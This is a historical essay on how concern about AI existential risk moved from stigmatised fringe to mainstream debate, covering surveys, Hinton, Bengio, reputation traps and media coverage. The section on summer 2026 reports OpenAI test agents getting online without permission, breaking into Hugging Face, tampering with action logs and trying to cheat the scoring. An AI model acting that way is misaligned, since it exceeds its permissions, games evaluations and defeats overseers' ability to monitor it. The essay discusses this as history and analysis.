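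The newest figures come from the news site Cybernews, which surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% ruled it out. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers lay in how people would use it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes what may be the same survey, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

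### Chatbots, Hinton and Bengio

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text that could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples. It impressed many people who followed the field, but the date given in surveys for machines outdoing people at everything moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. It moved by another 12 years in the fourteen months before October 2023, a period AI Impacts called "eventful", in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also started recruiting from six venues instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people, but most of it probably came from people watching machines hold a conversation.

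In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural networks Moravec had once considered a dead end, announced that he was leaving Google. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that he mainly wanted to be free to criticise the company. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio, who had once told Krueger's research group that fears about AI came from reading too much science fiction, was by then writing about how AI systems might go rogue.

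Wiener, Good and Bostrom had already made the main arguments, and Hinton and Bengio added no new ones. But deep learning researchers had been able to dismiss Stuart Russell as a man from the losing side of the field. They could not say that of Hinton or Bengio, who had done as much as anyone to make deep learning work. Their standing made the warning harder to ridicule but no sounder, since skill at training networks does not show what a superhuman one would do.

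Later that month both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. The statement was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executive of OpenAI and senior people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. The open letter of 2015, by contrast, had attracted its signatures partly by leaving out extinction.

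The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains why it was so short. Experts and the public were increasingly discussing AI's dangers, but it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones, and the statement was meant to overcome this obstacle. The organisers still believed in 2023 that speaking up was hard, though they did not say whether people feared ridicule, their employers or something else. A joint statement is a sensible remedy in any of these cases, because it is harder to single out one person for an opinion that several hundred colleagues have signed.

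### The summer of 2026

The subject did not gain ground steadily after that. According to a Bloomberg article from September 2026, published in Greek by Insider.gr, the "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Most attention had gone to how AI would affect the economy.

Then, in July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 of its AI agents, which were supposed to work isolated from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was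 scored so that they could cheat.

For decades, people who warned about machines pursuing the wrong goal had relied on imaginary examples involving bottle factories, paperclips and cleaning robots. They could now cite a break-in at a real company and a published investigation of it, although the break-in was far less serious than human extinction.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".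 In a series of video interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. The interviewers acknowledged that they had found people through their own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented.

These people gave short deadlines and large numbers under their own names, which the advocates of 2015 had carefully avoided doing. An AI researcher's deadline needs as much support as Kevin Warwick's did. But most of these people gave a probability, whereas Warwick had described the labour camps.

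### The paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), which appeared on 28 September 2026, is the strongest evidence of the subject's new standing. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The machines that start the process need only be good at AI research, so this version is closer to McAllester's "AI chain reaction" than to Good's original.

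The argument is that AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better at research, and that this larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but the computers of just one such company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if the software were good enough.

Good had left out a premise, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. Chan and colleagues discuss it at length, using a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort once machines do all the work:

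- if *r* is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades;
- if *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate;
- if *r* is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays there.

The cited estimates of *r*, from three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

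The estimates of *r* come from limited data and simplified models, and several obstacles might prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Some tasks may resist automation, and training a leading model can take three months or more, however skilled its designers are. The paper concludes that "preliminary evidence suggests that it could" happen and that "much uncertainty" remains. It recommends that governments require reports from the companies, develop ways to slow the process and prepare for its effects.

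Eric Horvitz, who convened AAAI's panel in 2008, was one of the authors, as was Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who is listed as a panellist in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Neither has necessarily changed their view, since either could have been among the panel's dissenters, or could have doubted in 2009 that an explosion was coming and thought in 2026 that one was possible. But the panel had recommended telling the public how unlikely an explosion was, and two of its members were now telling governments to prepare.

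Press coverage had changed as well. In 2009 a reporter had presented the Asilomar meeting as a story about a revolt by killer robots. Olson (2026), writing for Axios, took the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* from the conclusion of the paper he was covering.

The experts remain divided. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, often called a "godfather" of AI alongside Hinton and Bengio, took no part. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a more mundane interpretation of the same trend, in which AI helps AI researchers much as better programming languages and spreadsheets helped earlier workers. People who prefer that interpretation can disagree about the evidence without calling anyone a crank.

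### "Someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion"

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* stated that the question of extinction had moved "from the margins to mainstream" scientific and policy debate. Some of the old suspicion has survived. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer at the end of 2025, Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had written off research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their attitude to the wariness people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

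Rees and Horvitz had also compared talk of the singularity to religion, but they did so because its content reminded them of the Rapture. Saphra was describing how academics felt about being approached. People can react that way to a sound argument if they distrust the person making it, so her remark is better evidence of stigma than theirs.

She also told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had grown about twentyfold in three years. Students had reason to wonder in 2013 whether raising the subject would damage their careers, but by 2025 they had to worry about competition for places.

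Academics now mainly distrust the AI safety community and its habits. Safety researchers often publish on their own web forums instead of submitting to journals and conferences. Many live near one another in London or around San Francisco. A few donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, pay for much of the work. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer was criticising its own circle. Krueger has written that the confident claims on LessWrong, the best known of the forums, lead some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most sure of themselves.

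Some safety researchers agree with part of this. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a series of 17 interviews with them between March 2023 and February 2024, lists the mistakes they thought their movement had made. Common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theory and putting people off with "weird or extreme views".

Other complaints are ordinary criticism. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system deceives its makers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. Scientists who badly wanted a result in those earlier studies tended to see it. The group takes the risk of scheming seriously and wants better experiments. A safety researcher can answer this criticism by running one, but that would do little against the suspicion Saphra described.

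### Warnings as advertising

A newer accusation is that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race one another, attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets a few technology executives dominate the discussion. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru said that some of the people warning about AI had themselves put large sums into AI companies. *Transformer* makes a similar charge against executives who warn that AI could be catastrophic and then argue that they must build it first because they are the responsible ones.

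Critics had accused Warwick and de Garis of not knowing what they were talking about. The new critics accept that executives know their own products but suspect them of exaggerating for money. A respected professor could clear the subject of the charge of crankery by taking it up, as Russell and Hinton did, but an eminent scientist on a company's payroll makes the charge of salesmanship more plausible.

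Swoboda and colleagues examined the accusation. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also noted that many people who signed the 2023 statement were academics or others who did not share the executives' financial interests. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. The reasoning is stronger against the claim that the warnings have helped the companies than against the suspicion that executives hope they will.

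In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, the Future of Life Institute grants that AI companies have an incentive to create hype. It advises readers to take insiders' predictions "with a grain of salt", but adds that Hinton and Bengio hold similar views without working for the companies.

Former employees describe pressure in the opposite direction. One told Transformer that lawyers and communications staff at OpenAI combed research papers for anything unflattering. Another said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Both accounts can be true, because an executive may find a vague warning about the future useful while his staff block a specific finding about this year's product.

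The accusation is strongest against people who warn about AI and are paid to build it. When marketing came up in one of the 2026 video interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her, since a laboratory pays her salary.

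## How far the early predictions caused the stigma

Around 2011, people who disliked a warning about AI usually dismissed it as the work of a crank. The people whose earlier warnings had sounded most like that, such as Kevin Warwick, are easy to blame for this reaction. By 2026, critics were more likely to accuse a company of salesmanship than to mention Warwick.

One could blame the stigma on Warwick's predictions of labour camps and de Garis's of an artilect war, or more broadly on all talk of the singularity, from Moravec's robot children to Kurzweil's promise of immortality. But the stigma may instead have had other main causes, such as broken promises about AI, science fiction, researchers' career incentives, or the weakness of the arguments at a time when such machines were a long way off. In that case, it would have existed even if none of these people had written anything.

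All of these claims could be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things.

| If the main cause was | The stigma should begin | It should be strongest | Critics should mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick and de Garis | After 1996 | In Britain, where Warwick was famous | The two men, slavery, the artilect war |
| Singularity talk | After 1988, growing after 1999 | In the United States | Kurzweil, Vinge, Moravec, the Rapture |
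| Something else | Before 1988 | Wherever people do AI research | Films, broken promises, remote technology |

### Dates, countries and names

AI's poor reputation is older than any of these forecasters' books. McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field was on the border of crackpottery, and Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines had found few readers a decade earlier. But McDermott was writing about AI in general, and Good's paper was neglected rather than ridiculed.

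Attitudes to machine takeover may have hardened after 1972. In that year Donald Michie could ask computer scientists outright about a "takeover" by machines, but forty years later Müller and Bostrom worded their survey to avoid putting experts off. They avoided the term "singularity", which was not yet used in this sense in 1972, so any aversion to it must come from later talk of a singularity. They also avoided "artificial intelligence", but researchers had been giving that term a bad name since the 1950s.

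The mockery faded after about 2014, although the forecasters kept issuing warnings. Warwick was still describing a "terminator scenario" in 2019. By then, machines could see and converse, and eminent researchers had taken up the subject. The forecasters may have started the stigma, but their continued warnings were not enough to sustain it.

The comparison between countries gives the narrow claim some support. Britain was the only country where an AI society publicly protested against one of these men. Its American counterpart had put de Garis's artilect on a magazine cover. But Bostrom also founded his institute in Britain in 2005, and Price, Tallinn and Rees planned theirs there in 2012. These founders were philosophers, an astronomer and a software engineer, so their centres' success is weak evidence of what a computer science student could safely discuss. In Montreal, where Warwick was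 not particularly famous, Krueger's fellow students still looked at him as if he were crazy.

The names that people used are more informative.

| Date and place | Who was objecting or embarrassed | Whom or what they named |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, Britain | The British AI society | Warwick, Penrose, *Terminator* |
| 2003, Britain | Martin Rees | Vinge, Kurzweil, the Rapture |
| 2009, United States | The chairs of the AAAI panel | Kurzweil, popular novels and films |
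| 2012, international survey | Müller and Bostrom | "Singularity" and other AI vocabulary |
| 2013, United States | Some supporters of the Singularity Institute | Kurzweil |
| About 2014, Canada | Yoshua Bengio | Science fiction |
| 2016, United States | An anonymous AAAI Fellow | Bostrom |

Across the seven cases, Kurzweil appears three times, Warwick once, in Britain, and de Garis not at all. Seven cases are too few for statistics, and another historian might pick different ones, but a larger collection of insults is similar in character. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, collected dozens of them from critics in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), including "crypto-religious", "luddite", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "Frankenstein complex". These refer to religion, machine-breaking, a film and a novel. De Garis had accepted the comparison with Frankenstein, but critics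 could easily have thought of it without him.

Some people did say at the time that Warwick had done harm. The British society wrote that it avoided long-term predictions to discourage people like him, and an anonymous cybernetics graduate blamed him for a bad job interview. Neither was trying to study the dangers of AI. People who were trying to study them have explained the resistance they met or expected. Müller and Bostrom gave reasons for their wording, MIRI for its new name, and Krueger for his colleagues' reactions, and Huw Price has described how the Cambridge centre began. None of them named Warwick or de Garis as an obstacle.

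If an account of the stigma doesn't name someone, that is only weak evidence that he didn't contribute to it. Academics are often too polite to name a colleague, and people who meet with disapproval for raising AI risk seldom learn which television programme prompted it. A letter or interview that blames Warwick may well exist. Without one, the case that he and de Garis made AI risk disreputable is inferred from their lurid public statements and the subject's later bad reputation.

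Supporters of the Singularity Institute complained that strangers confused its work with Kurzweil's. Because of this direct testimony, the evidence that singularity talk caused some of the stigma is stronger than the evidence that Warwick and de Garis did. Warwick seems to have affected only what some British researchers were willing to say around 2000.

### How a bad name spreads

The simplest mechanism is guilt by association, in which people think less of a researcher because somebody disreputable has discussed the same subject. The cybernetics graduate's story is an example, if it is true. Guilt by association requires the listener to have heard of the disreputable person, which limits how much harm Warwick could have done outside Britain.

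Association with the singularity has lasted longer. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good to Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge, then attacks present-day research on existential risk. A history like this can damage Bostrom's credibility by associating him with those writers. But Grba also argues that Bostrom described how a superintelligent program might take over without explaining how anybody would come to build one. Bostrom's defenders can answer that objection, and they would need to do so even without the association with Kurzweil.

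Professional societies can also damage a reputation deliberately. In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists separate science from everything else. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed how useful science was when he was competing with the clergy and how pure it was when he was competing with engineers. Gieryn thought that scientists draw these boundaries to win authority from other professions, to push out rivals who claim the same authority, and to shift blame onto outsiders.

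The British society's complaint about Warwick fits the second purpose well. He was a professor with a national television audience, and the society said he was no spokesman for AI. The AAAI chairs came closer to the third purpose when they traced public fear to novels and films. In both cases the researchers were protecting their right to speak for the field. The British society was equally irritated with Penrose, which suggests they would have wanted to protect that right whoever was getting the attention.

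Boundary-work is a better description than explanation, though, because it fits almost any disagreement about expertise, including those in which the people drawing the boundary are right. For example, scientists draw a boundary when they tell the public that an astrologer is not an astronomer.

Price's idea of a "reputation trap" explains how a subject's bad name could outlast the people who caused it. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) uses the example of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen at about room temperature. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced it in 1989, but other laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and most physicists dismissed the subject.

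1. A subject gets a bad name, deservedly or not.
2. Scientists who approach it with an open mind risk their own reputations.
3. Most respectable scientists therefore stay away.
4. The people who remain already look disreputable, so nobody examines new evidence from them.

A few early embarrassments can matter for decades if a subject falls into such a trap, which is the best theoretical reason to suspect that a handful of forecasters did a lot of harm. The founding of the Cambridge centre also fits this explanation. When Price mentioned to Rees in 2012 that some of its proposed subjects had a poor reputation, Rees replied that this was why the project was important. They decided to use their own reputations and Cambridge's as a "reputational counterweight" until they could tell which neglected risks deserved attention.

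But scientists may also avoid a subject because its claims are wrong. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, answered Price by pointing out that cold fusion ought to produce gamma rays and that nobody had detected any. That objection rests on evidence rather than anyone's reputation. Outsiders can tell a reputation trap from a sound rejection only by how scientists treat new work.

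By that test, AI risk was never as badly trapped as cold fusion. Price describes two senior Swedish physicists who proposed a mechanism for a cold fusion device in 2015 and reported that a journal had declined to have their paper reviewed and a physics preprint archive had refused to post it. In contrast, a leading AI journal published McDermott's criticism of Kurzweil in 2006, a philosophy journal ran a symposium on Chalmers's singularity paper a few years later, and AAAI set up a panel to discuss the subject. Students might still have feared for their careers, but they could have found the arguments in a university library.

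### False alarms that had not yet failed

People might also have stopped trusting warnings about AI because earlier ones had proved false. False alarms have this effect in at least one field, tornado forecasting. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published a study of tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004. They compared places by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows, and used a statistical model to allow for other differences between tornadoes.

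Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The likely reason is that people who have sheltered several times for nothing are slower to shelter the next time. Simmons and Sutter inferred this from the casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings.

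A tornado warning proves true or false within hours, but the warnings about AI had much later dates. Warwick's forecast of labour camps in 2050, for example, had not failed by 2009, however foolish it sounded. Some forecasts can't fail at all because they are too vague. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that people often state long-range forecasts too imprecisely for anybody to judge them.

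The predictions that had failed by then were mostly promises, such as de Garis's billion-neuron brain. Listeners may not have distinguished promises from warnings, and someone who had heard too much about thinking machines could reasonably have discounted both. They may also have remembered false alarms from elsewhere, such as the "millennium bug", which caused little trouble on 1 January 2000, partly because programmers had spent years fixing it. Warwick gave his Christmas Lectures at the end of that year, but nobody seems to have measured whether the millennium bug made his audience more sceptical.

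If researchers thought less of Warwick in 2000, they therefore did so because his story seemed implausible to them at the time. They could make that judgement about him or his argument without any forecast having failed.

### The promises that had failed

AI's own record better explains the silence among researchers. Muehlhauser (2016) thought experts stopped discussing human-level machines after about 1973 partly because they had learned from the failure of the early optimism. A history he quotes describes older researchers in the 1980s warning younger ones not to claim too much. A researcher who had learned that lesson would avoid any long-range forecast about AI, including a warning.

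The dates support this explanation, since the change came fifteen years before *Mind Children*. But it does not fully explain why students laughed at Krueger. Caution about forecasts should make people decline to guess, but his colleagues found the question itself absurd.

However, the broken promises and the singularity talk may not be separate causes. Muehlhauser sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, largely on mailing lists. His counts are rough, because the four categories add up to 75 rather than 65. He also warns that the people who collected the forecasts had ties to these futurists and might have found different ones if they had looked elsewhere. Still, his findings suggest that AI researchers largely stopped talking about human-level machines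 and futurists took over the subject. By 2000, a newcomer reading about it would therefore mostly have found Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil.

### Films and newspapers

Science fiction had given the public the idea of dangerous machines long before Warwick did. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, examined how far the press had spread the same idea. They searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found more than 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

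Throughout the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, fewer than eight a year on average, even though a mention counted if only one worker identified it. As a share of articles about AI, fear of losing control was more than three times as common in recent years as in the 1980s.

An American researcher who relied on the *Times* in 2000 would therefore have read very little about machines taking over. The paper's coverage of AI as a whole had reached its lowest level in 1995, two years before Warwick's book. It began to climb steeply in late 2009, and by 2016 AI's share of the paper's articles had more than quadrupled, according to *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, HackerNoon's summary of the study. Articles about loss of control thus became more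 common as academics began to take the subject seriously. Better technology probably drove both trends, but alarming articles evidently did not stop the subject from becoming respectable.

The study can't establish what effect Warwick had, because most of his publicity was in British newspapers and on British television. It also counts only articles, and people may remember one vivid documentary longer than many news reports. But it does show that the association between AI and science fiction in the newspaper's own subject keywords was strongest in the early 1990s, when Warwick was not yet famous and de Garis was just starting on his artificial brain. The film *Terminator 2* came out in 1991.

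### Careers and funding

AI researchers also had financial reasons to keep quiet. Yampolskiy lists about 35 objections to worrying about AI in six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety research itself, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. Two of the objections he classes as biased directly concern reputation.

One argument, which he calls "Keep it Quiet", is that public discussion of the danger may lead to a loss of funding, regulation or another AI winter. He reports that after he and a colleague wrote about how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers got in touch with concerns about the effect on AI's development and funding. This is direct testimony that researchers discouraged such work for reasons other than its quality. However, it dates from the 2010s, and the researchers were afraid of the new paper's effects, not embarrassed by an old prediction.

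The other is "Anti-Media Bias". Yampolskiy thinks sensational reporting has given many AI researchers an aversion to the Terminator, so that any mention of risk reminds them of Hollywood. He is inferring what other people think and offers no survey to support it, though it does match Bengio's early remark about science fiction.

About half of the objections on the list concern priorities or technical matters, such as that superintelligence is too far off, that somebody could turn the machine off, or that drives such as self-preservation don't appear unless a programmer puts them in. Yampolskiy did not count how often researchers make each objection, so the list can't show which of them matter most. He is also a committed advocate who calls some of his opponents "deniers". But he had good reason to include past embarrassments if he thought they were an obstacle, and his classification has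 no entry for the failed or lurid predictions of earlier academics. It cites de Garis for the view that humanity should make room for superior beings. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy cites, without apparent embarrassment, de Garis's forecast of a war over artilects as a possible further risk.

Career incentives help to explain why a field with a history of funding cuts was slow to discuss its own dangers. On their own, they can't explain the stigma, because researchers had even more money at stake in 2023, when several hundred of them signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

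### A weak argument about a large danger

Researchers may have dismissed the warnings on their merits, because they found the case for machine takeover weak or thought such machines too remote to worry about. The best-known forecasts had serious gaps, and Selman's account of the AAAI panel suggests that the panel's doubts were largely about timing.

Scientific caution can delay the acceptance of a good idea even when nobody has embarrassed its supporters. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who in 1896 made the first estimate of how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the earth. Something like a scientific consensus formed only about eighty years later. According to the post, science, like a court, excludes some kinds of evidence to avoid mistakes, and so reaches the truth more slowly than some individuals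 do. Arguments about superintelligence were speculative, as his had been, and might have been accepted slowly no matter who made them.

Price thinks this caution is dangerous when the possible harm is great enough. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 and killed seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everybody.

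By this standard, an argument for catastrophe cannot be ignored just because it is weak, since the chance that its conclusion is true may still exceed one in 10 million. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities for an event with no precedent. Almost every prediction of catastrophe would also meet so low a threshold, including Warwick's, with its incinerators. Price's principle is good advice for a society deciding whether a few people should look into a danger, but it does not oblige a particular researcher to spend a career on it.

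Reasonable doubt about the subject was different from stigma. A computer scientist in 2005 could sensibly have said that the danger from AI was remote, that nobody knew how to work on it, and that robot vision was a better use of the next ten years. Thinking less of a colleague who chose to work on it and did so carefully would have been stigma. Remoteness and weak arguments explain most of the lack of interest, but the embarrassment needs some other cause, such as films, broken promises or association with futurists.

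### The case that visions helped

Robert Geraci, the scholar of religion who compared these forecasts with apocalyptic belief, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that they helped AI, because books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others promote public and private funding for robotics and AI. He drew on interviews with roboticists and AI researchers, among others. He considers Moravec and Kurzweil the movement's principal authors, and Warwick and de Garis supporting ones.

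Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, reports a survey of robotics enthusiasts in which 30% had read at least one book of this kind, with Moravec and Kurzweil by far the most popular authors. He recruited respondents through a robotics website and elsewhere, so keen readers may have been more likely to answer. In June 2008 the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the singularity. Most of the contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible, but the editors considered the subject worth an issue. The next year Kurzweil and his partners opened Singularity University at a NASA research park with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on its first graduate programme.

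When Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older staff knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. They may have avoided the subject out of embarrassment, or it may simply not have come up in their work. Geraci notes that these beliefs have no bearing on the details of robotics research.

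Geraci's evidence about money is weaker than his evidence about attention, and it mainly concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in favour of a bill on nanotechnology research, and Geraci credits the advocacy of Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on the field. Industry and scientists also wanted the money, and Geraci does not show what Congress would have spent without Kurzweil.

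Even if the visions brought in money, they could still have harmed people who worried about AI. Kurzweil promised longer lives and cleverer minds, and investors attracted by that had no particular reason to fund research on keeping machines under control. The same books could have made the public more excited about AI while making concern about its dangers sound, to computer scientists, like part of the same religion.

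But the visionaries did get officials to consider the danger at least once. During the debate on the nanotechnology bill, members of Congress raised concerns about human cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines, and the final text included those concerns. The president signed the bill in December 2003, more than five years before AAAI's panel met at Asilomar.
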